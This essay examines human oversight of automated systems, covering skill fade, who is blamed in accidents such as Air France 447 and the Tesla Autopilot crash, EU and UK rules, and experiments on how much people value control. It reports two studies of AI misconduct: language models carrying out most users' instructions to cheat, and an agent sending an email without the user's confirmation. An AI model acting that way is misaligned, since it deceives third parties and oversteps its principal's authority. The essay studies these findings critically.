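Whether AI software improves detection in colonoscopy overall depends on how often doctors work without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If the software raises doctors' original detection rate by 8.1 points when it is on, and their rate falls 6 points below the original when it is off, overall detection improves if the software is on for more than 43% of colonoscopies. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some doctors in those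 trials had already become worse at unaided work, which would exaggerate the benefit. If the 8.1 points are a gain over the reduced rate, the software has to be on for more than 74% of colonoscopies. A hospital that always uses the software would have little reason to worry about lost skill, except when the software breaks down.

Code review is a harder case for the argument, because a programmer who checks an agent's work may never have to write the program by hand and usually has time to ask a colleague for help. Shen and Tamkin accept that some skills can fade. They left code writing out of their quiz because a search or an AI tool can easily correct syntax errors, and they expect remembering syntax to matter less in future. But a reviewer needs to read code, find errors and understand the design for every review, even when the agent never breaks down. A reviewer who has lost these skills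 may approve a faulty program without realising there was any reason to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Someone with little programming skill could use the same shortcuts, but would miss a security flaw that a skilled reader might find in a program that otherwise works normally.

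Supervising work does not always require the skill to do it. People who wear insulin pumps, for example, can judge the treatment from their glucose readings. The skill matters more when a bad result looks like a good one. Automated reviewers could take over some of that checking, but someone would have to be able to judge whether the reviewers are good at it.

Many of today's supervisors learned their work before the machine arrived. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County who noticed that some risk scores looked wrong are an example. An employer could conclude from their success that supervision works, and find out otherwise only after those supervisors retire.

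### Keeping the skill

The obvious remedy is to practise without the machine. Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, and a 2022 advisory circular on managing the flight path also covers manual flying. Casner and colleagues warn that pilots who steer by hand but follow the flight director probably do not practise reading the instruments enough. Steering by hand also does not exercise navigation skills if the computer still selects the route. Practice on real flights adds to the crew's workload, so it is best done in good weather and light traffic.

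The evidence that such practice works is weaker than the advice suggests. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and how well pilots flew by hand, but so few pilots were practising fully that the study could easily have missed a real link.

Simulators let people practise handling failures that would be too dangerous to create in flight. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can help to maintain mental skills, and a study in anaesthesia found that complex procedural skills lasted at least a year after one session in a realistic simulator. But in Casner and colleagues' own experiment, seven pilots flew for airlines that at least sometimes had them practise with puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the false readings no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures,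 which would not prepare pilots for an unfamiliar one. Varying the failures should help, though each session takes a crew off its normal duties. *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that developers have struggled for decades to find a cost-effective way to maintain skills that people may never use.

Another option is to rotate people between supervising the machine and doing the work themselves. Doctors at the Polish centres did something similar, alternating between days with and without AI, yet their unaided detection fell. If the AI caused that fall, alternating days is not enough. The Norwegian results are slight evidence that longer periods without AI might work better, but a company would then get less help from the machine.

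People may also ignore a rule against using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in a second study with stricter warnings. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. Instead of policing how people practice, an employer could occasionally test them without AI, which would at least show who had kept the skill.

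A smaller change is to attempt each task before looking at the machine's answer. Pilots are already supposed to do something similar when the flight computer calculates where to begin the descent, by checking its answer with a rough calculation of their own. A common rule of thumb allows three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet, so a descent of 30,000 feet should begin about 90 nautical miles out. The calculation takes seconds and makes a large error by the computer easy to spot.

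The programming trial offers some indirect support for having learners attempt a task first, because participants who solved the problems without AI learned more. However, four of those 26 did not finish the second task in time, while everyone with AI did. The two participants with the highest average score had also let the AI write the code first and questioned it afterwards. Two people are too few to prove much, but their results suggest that a learner might do as well by studying the answer as by attempting the task first.

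Attempting the task first is also impractical in some work. A doctor who examined the bowel before seeing the software's markings would have to look over it twice. This would prolong an uncomfortable procedure for every patient to protect a skill the doctor may need only when the software is off.

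## Who is responsible when control is shared

A supervisor who has lost the skill to judge a machine's work may still have to answer for it. That conflicts with the widely held principle that people should answer for an outcome only as far as they could affect it. Billings relied on this principle when he argued that pilots who bear responsibility need final authority.

Delegation makes the principle hard to apply, because many people affect the outcome at different times. Engineers decide how a car recognises obstacles, managers decide what to tell buyers about it, and the owner decides when to switch it on. After a crash, the public may blame whoever was in the driver's seat, even if that person could have done little to prevent it. In other cases, so many people may have contributed that nobody is held responsible.

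American aviation rules make one person responsible for a safe flight. Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, told a 2026 conference that pilots can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but cannot delegate this responsibility. According to Aerospace America, she thinks this is a bad arrangement because people are poor at watching for rare failures, as Bainbridge also warned.

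### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected when its airspeed sensors iced over.

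The controls also changed to alternate law, which lacks the usual protection against a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and a stall warning sounded. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but he kept pulling. At one point the other pilot was pushing forward while he pulled back, and neither knew it, because an Airbus side stick does not let a pilot feel what the other is doing.

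The angle of attack became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to cause the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators cited training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew as well as the crew's response, but American news reports focused on the pilots. In a CNN story that Elish quotes, readers learned only in the second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also criticises the certification rules, under which an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. The autopilot on flight 447 met that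 standard, so under those rules only the crew could have failed.

The pilots did have some power over the outcome, and Elish accepts that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. Her evidence is mainly news coverage and accident reports, and she writes about public blame rather than legal liability. But accident reports give a distorted picture of pilots, as Pritchett explained. Something technical goes wrong on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights, and the crew usually deals with it without anyone hearing about it.

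Elish contrasts flight 447 with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine could deliver radiation while displaying an error that suggested it had not. The technician would then repeat the dose. The technicians had no way to know that the first dose had been delivered, and the blame went to the manufacturer.

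It was harder to say who at the manufacturer should be held responsible. Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 to illustrate the "problem of many hands", in which so many programmers and executives are involved that each one's responsibility is hard to determine. Making the company liable solves part of this problem, because victims can get compensation without identifying the individual at fault.

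### A jury divides the blame

Courts can also divide responsibility between a company and a user. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he still had to watch the road. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that McGee bent down to look for his dropped phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

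McGee admitted he was wrong to let his phone distract him, and settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides family. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla said its technology had nothing to do with the crash, while the plaintiffs argued that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. Tesla also argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

In August 2025 a federal jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla must pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in total losses. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, make up 82% of the award, so most of what Tesla owes reflects the jury's view of its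 conduct rather than its share of the losses.

The verdict fits the principle that responsibility should follow power. McGee could have kept his eyes on the road. But drivers who only monitor a machine predictably lose concentration, and Tesla could have done more about that, for example by limiting the roads where Autopilot worked.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was still pending in November, when Tesla argued that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that the car was defective and that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo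 $243M Crash Verdict*).

Other groups have joined in because the case could affect manufacturers. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say the verdict could stifle innovation, as Kang (2026) reports in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responds that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026).

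### Three legal designs

A jury assigns responsibility after harm has occurred. Legislators can also decide in advance what power a person must have over a machine, or who will be responsible for it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to give human overseers real power over high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and policing. The maker must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

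These duties do not apply yet. For systems in fields such as employment, education and credit, they were to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the amendment delays the start by 12 months, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, to 2 August 2028.

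Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, people have a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The law makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to or that another law authorises. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

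The word "solely" could have created a loophole, since a bank could have an employee click "approve" on every refusal. European data protection authorities say that token review does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

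The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves liability away from the person in the driver's seat. Once the government authorises a car as self-driving, a company is responsible for how it drives. While the system is on, the person in the seat generally commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. They remain responsible for things like insurance, and for the driving once the car has asked them to take over and given them time to do so. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

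The British design follows the principle most closely, because the company that designs how the car drives has the most control over it. But it would not have helped McGee, because a system that needs its driver to watch the road does not qualify as self-driving. The driver therefore stays liable in the cars where attention is most likely to lapse. The Act does make it an offence to market those cars in a way likely to confuse people about whether they can drive themselves.

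Article 14 keeps the person as a safeguard and requires others to equip that person for the job. This is fairer than leaving the person unequipped, but it assumes that a well-equipped person can do the job.

### Can oversight make things worse?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan rejects that assumption. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that they give people a task that research shows people do badly. For example, the bail judges' overrides mostly made predictions worse.

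Green also objects that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. If critics say that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, the agency can reply that a person has the last word. It can then adopt a system it could not otherwise defend, and when the system makes a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame the person for not catching it. Elish describes how an operator comes to absorb the blame after an accident, whereas Green argues that a law can set this up in advance.

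In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider risk scores produced by a company's secret method when sentencing, partly because the judges were free to disregard them. That freedom protects a defendant only if judges can tell when a score is wrong, and they could not see how the company had calculated it.

Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence. This would place responsibility with people who can reject the whole system.

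A defender of overrides can support such a review but still object that it would miss individual mistakes. Suppose a benefits agency approves an accurate system, and the system later refuses a claimant because her file includes someone else's income. No review before adoption could have found that error. The claimant can find it, but she needs someone with the power to reverse the decision.

Appeals also use a reviewer's attention better than routine checks do. The reviewer in the earlier invented example corrected 60% of errors and spoiled 4% of correct choices, and so did slightly more harm than good over 1,000 choices with 50 errors. If people appeal against half the errors and only 5% of the correct choices, the same reviewer sees 25 errors and about 48 correct choices, corrects 15 of the errors, and spoils about two of the correct choices.

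Real appeals may be harder to judge than the average case, which would reduce the gain. Many people also never learn that a machine made a mistake about them, or lack the time to challenge it, and hardly anyone appeals against an error in their favour. Even so, the example suggests that letting people override a machine's decision on appeal can be worthwhile even where routine human checks have failed. Appeals don't help in cases such as a car crash, where the harm happens before anyone can appeal.

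### How blame changes decisions

How a system distributes blame can influence people's choices before anything goes wrong. Albright found evidence of this in about 131,000 bail cases in Kentucky. Officials scored each defendant from 0 to 24 and told the judge whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The law did not change how officials calculated risk.

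Among defendants covered by the recommendation, the share whom judges released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. The share did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, but Albright estimates that they had already used it in about 80% of cases, so most of the increase seems to come from the recommendation itself.

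Albright explains this with a model in which judges care about their reputation. A judge requires money bail if

P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detention

where the first probability is the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or is arrested again, and the second is the chance that a defendant who has to pay stays in jail. With invented numbers, suppose a defendant has a 15% chance of misconduct, which would cost the judge 5 units of reputation, and a 50% chance of staying in jail, which would cost 1 unit. The judge compares 0.75 with 0.5 and requires money. If the recommendation lets the judge share the blame for misconduct, and so reduces its cost to 3 units, the comparison is 0.45 with 0.5 and the judge releases the defendant. The defendant is no less likely to reoffend, but the mistake has become cheaper for the judge.

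The study did not measure how much judges feared blame. They may have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature, or because overriding it required a reason, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Whatever made them follow it, much of the responsibility belongs to the legislators who chose the cut-off. The recommendation covered 90% of cases at a time when judges were lenient in only 32%, so it was a policy decision, not an automatic result of the risk scores.

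Delegation can also make it easier to be dishonest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups delegated the reporting to a simple program. One wrote a rule for each number on the die, one chose a set of examples for the program to learn from, and one turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

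About 95% of the people who reported die rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who delegated the reporting to a machine by writing rules, 50% of those who chose examples and 15% of those who set a goal. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without having to spell it out. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly deny that they wanted the machine to cheat.

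The measure exaggerates the dishonesty of people who used the dial. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone who picked at random would count as a cheat six times out of seven. However, the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported. The stakes were low, since honest reports earned 35 cents and cheating could add at most 25 cents. With larger sums, people might be more careful or more tempted to cheat.

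The people who only set a goal were the least honest in these results, which is awkward for supporters of supervisory control. A sales manager who tells an agent to maximise renewals has not told it to mislead customers, but may be content not to ask how it succeeds. The principle of responsibility suggests that the manager should answer for methods they could have foreseen and forbidden.

An employee told to cheat might also refuse. In further experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people gave written instructions to human or machine agents. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in a task about declaring income for tax. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions was the most effective remedy. The models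 included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

### Records that make blame traceable

A manager's claim to have wanted honest sales is hard to disprove unless someone has kept the manager's instructions. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

To work out who had power over an outcome, an investigator needs to know what goal and limits the person set, which version of the machine was running, what data it received and what it did. The record should also include what the person saw, how long they had to respond and what they chose, along with who approved the system for use and what its tests had shown. The Kentucky court data do not show what officials told the judge in each case, so an investigator cannot tell from them whether a judge who required money bail had heard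 the risk level.

The company that made the machine often holds the records. Tesla said it did not have key data from the crash in the Benavides case, but an expert for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer, the Washington Post reported after the trial. Victims who cannot pay for such an expert may have to rely on laws that require records. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also identify the people who checked each match.

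An incomplete record can make the operator look more at fault than they were. If a log shows only that a developer approved a command at 14:02, the developer looks responsible for everything that followed. But the prompt may have shown only `python3 setup.py`, with no hint that the file would delete a database. The log should therefore keep the prompt exactly as the developer saw it.

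## Whether control has value apart from results

People usually argue for human control as a means to something else, such as fewer accidents, better prices or a fairer distribution of blame. But a person can accept that a machine would choose as well as they would or better, and still want to make the choice themselves. A man buying his sister a birthday present may know that a shopping agent would find something she liked slightly more, but pick the present himself because he wants it to come from him.

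The wish to keep control for its own sake is hard to tell apart from confidence. People who refuse to delegate may value making the choice themselves, or they may believe, perhaps wrongly, that they will choose better. Economists have tried to separate the two motives by measuring how much money people give up to stay in control.

### The price of a decision right

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, paired participants as principals and agents. Whoever held the right to decide in a pair ran a project and chose how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made success more likely. The principal held the right at first and set the minimum effort the agent would have to make to receive it. Principals also chose how much effort they would make if they kept the right.

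These answers defined two gambles, one for keeping the right and one for handing it to an agent who made exactly the minimum effort. A principal who sets the minimum sensibly should be indifferent between them. Later, Bartling and colleagues presented the same gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision right attached, and measured the certain sum each was worth to the principal. If principals had cared only about money, the two lotteries would have been worth the same. Most principals valued the delegation lottery more highly, by about 17% on average. They had therefore demanded extra money to give up the right.

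Confidence cannot easily explain this, because a known rule set the chance of success based on effort, not talent. Nor can a dislike of risk, which would affect a gamble equally with or without the decision right. But the agent was another person with interests of their own, so principals may have disliked depending on someone else's will. They might not feel the same about depending on a machine.

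*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) used a quiz, where confidence could matter, and measured that confidence directly. According to a 2012 draft of the paper, students at the University of Delaware looked for 15 seconds at each of 20 logic questions, ten that they would answer later and ten that an anonymous partner would answer. They estimated their own chance of getting each of their questions right and the partner's chance on each of the others. They learned only afterward that they would choose between bets. One bet paid $20 if they answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if the partner answered a different one correctly.

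A group with accurate beliefs that cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time. In the published results, betting on themselves was the better choice by participants' own estimates in 56.4% of decisions, but they did so in 64.9%. Overconfidence can account for the first 6.4 percentage points above one half. The other 8.5 points come from the control premium, the money people give up to have a result depend on themselves. The average participant would sacrifice 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets for this control.

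People varied widely around that average. In the draft, 69 participants chose as if they had a consistent price for control. By the stricter of two methods, which counts people as willing to pay only if they visibly gave up money, 45 of them would pay nothing, 18 would pay something and six would pay to avoid control. Participants also wanted control mainly when it cost them little. When one bet's chance of paying off seemed more than 20 percentage points higher than the other's, they almost always took that bet. When the two chances were within ten points of each other, participants bet on themselves in 65.8% of decisions, compared with the 53.8% that their estimates implied.

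Some participants may have disliked betting on a stranger they knew little about. To test this, Owens and colleagues gave one group the partner's score on an earlier quiz and other clues. In that group, the overall gap between estimates and choices nearly disappeared, but the average price individuals put on control did not fall. In their draft, they treat these results as evidence that uncertainty about the partner was not the cause, but the groups were small and the two measures gave conflicting results.

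### When people overstate their chances on purpose

The method could also make the control premium look too small. To reward honest estimates, Owens and colleagues had a computer draw a random percentage. If a participant's estimate was higher than the draw, the participant won $20 for answering the question correctly. If it was lower, the participant got a lottery ticket with the drawn chance of winning $20.

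Someone who thinks their chance of being right is 60% should say so if they care only about money. But someone who would rather depend on their own answer than on a lottery can say 70%, which an experimenter would record as overconfidence. They then keep the bet on themselves when the lottery's drawn chance of winning is between 60% and 70%, even though the lottery offers better odds. This happens one time in ten and costs them about $1 when it does, so exaggerating costs about 10 cents on average.

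*Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters: Controlling for Control* tries to measure this distortion. It reports that people overstated their beliefs about themselves by 18% in order to keep control, and that at least 68% of what would normally be taken for overconfidence was deliberate. If something similar happened in the quiz experiment, some of the 6.4 points that look like overconfidence are part of the control premium.

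Whether people have a reason to keep control depends partly on why they want it. Owens and colleagues note that a person who loses money through a mistaken belief is clearly worse off, but that this is less clear for someone who pays for control because they like having it. That person has bought something they want, as they might by paying extra for a window seat.

The value of control for its own sake gives people a reason to keep choices whose consequences they bear themselves. It is a poor reason for a bail judge to override a risk score, because the judge's mistakes harm defendants and the public. Likewise, if a merchant sets prices for the enjoyment of it and sets them badly, the company loses money.

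### Small adjustments to an algorithm

In their 2015 paper *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms them. The researchers later tested ways to overcome this reluctance in experiments that paid participants for accurate forecasts and let them use either their own or an algorithm's. Many more participants chose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference.

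*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* attributes this result to a wish to be the author of an outcome. Participants might instead have thought that their adjustments would improve the forecasts. That is plausible when people can change a forecast freely, but less so when they can change it by only a few points, which cannot correct a large error. Their indifference to the size of the adjustment suggests that they wanted some control, even if only a little.

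A small override can improve results even if every adjustment makes the forecast worse, because more people may then use the algorithm. In an invented example, an algorithm's forecasts are wrong by 10 points on average and people's own forecasts by 15. If 40% of people accept an algorithm they cannot adjust and the rest use their own forecasts, the average error is 13 points. If people can change the forecast by up to 2 points, the algorithm's average error rises to 12 at worst. If 70% then accept it, the average error across everyone falls to 12.9 points. The gain is larger if some adjustments help or do less than the maximum harm.

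The gain depends on people being free to reject the algorithm. If a retailer can apply the algorithm's price without its merchants' agreement, letting them alter the price slightly doesn't increase the algorithm's use, although it may make them happier. Small adjustments also suit numerical decisions, such as how many coats to order, better than all-or-nothing actions, such as deleting a database.

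A small override can also mislead people. Users who know that they can change a forecast by only 2 points can decide whether that much control is worth having. But a company that lets them think they are in charge exploits their wish for control without satisfying it, and might even blame them for a bad forecast that they could hardly have changed.

### Choosing not to choose

The experiments with money also found people who would pay to avoid control. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends such people in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), arguing that deciding to leave a choice to someone else is an exercise of autonomy. People may do this because they are busy, know too little, find the choice unpleasant or don't want the responsibility. A woman who asks an adviser to manage her pension has chosen to give her attention to other things. An employer who insists that she pick the funds herself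 overrides that decision. Sunstein calls this paternalism, even though the employer may think it respects her freedom.

For Sunstein, whether people should choose depends largely on the cost of making decisions and the cost of mistakes. The value of control can be added to these. A person then has reason to keep a choice if

v > d + (Lₚ − Lₘ)

where v is what choosing is worth to them for its own sake, d is the cost of the time and effort it takes, and Lₚ and Lₘ are the expected losses from the person's mistakes and the machine's. If both would choose equally well, only v and d matter.

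In the quiz experiment, v was between $0.62 and $1.19 for a bet worth about $8. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, that would justify spending roughly two to three and a half minutes on the decision. But a person who would pay a dollar to direct a project probably wouldn't pay a dollar for each of the 200 commands that carry it out. If the dollar covers all 200, each command is worth half a cent, or about one second of attention. So the taste for control that these experiments measured is a better reason to keep a few choices about the goal than to approve every step.

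*Bias-Self-Management and the Role of Autonomy in Motivating* gives some support to Sunstein's view that people can use their freedom to limit it. Its participants chose contracts that imposed a loss if they failed, because they expected the threat to make them work harder. The paper also reports that having a choice made people more productive, beyond any gain from getting work that suited them better. Part of the value of control may therefore lie in better results, though only where the person still does the work.

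The main objection to Sunstein's argument is that people who delegate repeatedly may lose their sense of what they want, even if they delegate freely and for good reason each time. Someone who lets an agent choose dinner every night, for example, may no longer know after several years what they like to eat. Sunstein himself counts learning as a reason for people to choose actively, since they often find out what they want by choosing.

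This loss would differ from a loss of skill. An instructor can test whether a pilot still holds the right altitude, but only the person using the agent can say whether a dinner, a novel or a holiday suits them. If their preferences have come to follow the agent's suggestions, their satisfaction is no longer evidence that the agent is choosing well.

A defender of delegation can answer that nobody develops preferences about everything. A person who stops choosing dinners may spend the time choosing music and end up with more considered tastes overall. That answer works for someone who delegates selectively, but less well for someone whose agent also picks the music. The freedom to take a choice back also doesn't help much if the person no longer has any view about it.

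### Which activities people want to keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of an activity they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The survey ran from April to July 2026 and covered 45 activities in nine areas of life. Each person judged one activity from each area on a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

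| Area | Average automation wanted (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

People seldom wanted to hand over everything (15% of answers) or nothing (16%). For mental health and emotional support, 32% of answers were "none". The high score for learning is surprising, since a machine cannot learn a language for someone. Most respondents probably had a tutor in mind.

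People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it. This is the survey's closest evidence that control has value apart from results, but the effect was small. With other factors held constant, people who were extremely worried wanted about 0.3 points less automation on the 0–4 scale than people who weren't worried, while people who trusted the AI agent completely wanted about 1.9 points more than people who didn't trust it at all. Whether an activity affected people's long-term well-being or identity made no significant difference. These are only correlations, but they suggest that people decide what to delegate mostly by how well they expect the machine to do it.

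Wheeler and colleagues also asked how people would want the AI to do the task. They conclude that people often want to keep the final say while the AI does much of the work. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming". However, people explicitly asked for review, approval or a similar power in only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers, while in 48% they asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the finished result. The true share who want a final say is probably higher than 8.8%, because some people may not think to mention it, but the figure is weak support for the conclusion. Wheeler and colleagues also put this question only to people who wanted at least some automation.

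### Regret after delegating

People who only imagine an agent acting for them may not know how they would feel if it did. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students used it to find a tuition deadline, write and send an email to a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check which file to submit for an assignment. After each of the five tasks, they rated the agent from 1 to 5.

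Students trusted the agent less on the email task than on the others, with an average rating of 3.10 compared with 3.80 to 3.95. They also had a stronger wish for it to ask before acting, averaging 4.65 compared with 2.40 to 2.85. All 20 wrote that the agent had sent the email without asking them to confirm it, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, which is regret that an agent went beyond what the person would have authorised, even though it made no error.

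High stakes alone did not produce the same reaction. The wish for approval was lowest on the assignment task, even though submitting the wrong file could lower a student's grade. The agent only recommended a file on that task, and the student still had to submit it. An email, by contrast, reaches another person under the student's name and can't be taken back.

The regret may still have been partly about results. The email had the lowest success rating, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks. One student who had told the agent to send it still wanted a chance to review it, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". That student wanted a better email, but others may have minded a machine speaking for them, however well it did so. The ratings do not distinguish between these reasons. All the students also did the tasks in the same order with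 the same agent, so the reaction may partly reflect surprise the first time it acted without asking.

Neither study observed people choosing how much to delegate. Wheeler and colleagues asked people about imaginary agents, and the students in the other study used a real agent but had to use it for every task. In the experiments on decision rights, quizzes and forecasts, people gave up money or chose a method that affected their pay, so their choices are better evidence of how much they value control.

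Behaviour can also differ from stated wishes. The students strongly agreed that they would prefer to approve important actions (4.60 out of 5), yet many users of Claude Code turn approval prompts off. Both the students' answers and the users' behaviour could reflect real preferences, since approving one email takes a student a few seconds, while a developer may face hundreds of prompts about routine commands. Researchers could learn which steps people care about by letting them spend a little of their pay to preview each action. People might, for example, buy previews of emails but not of file searches. To test whether people value control for its own sake, the researchers would also have to offer previews of emails that people already believed they could not improve.
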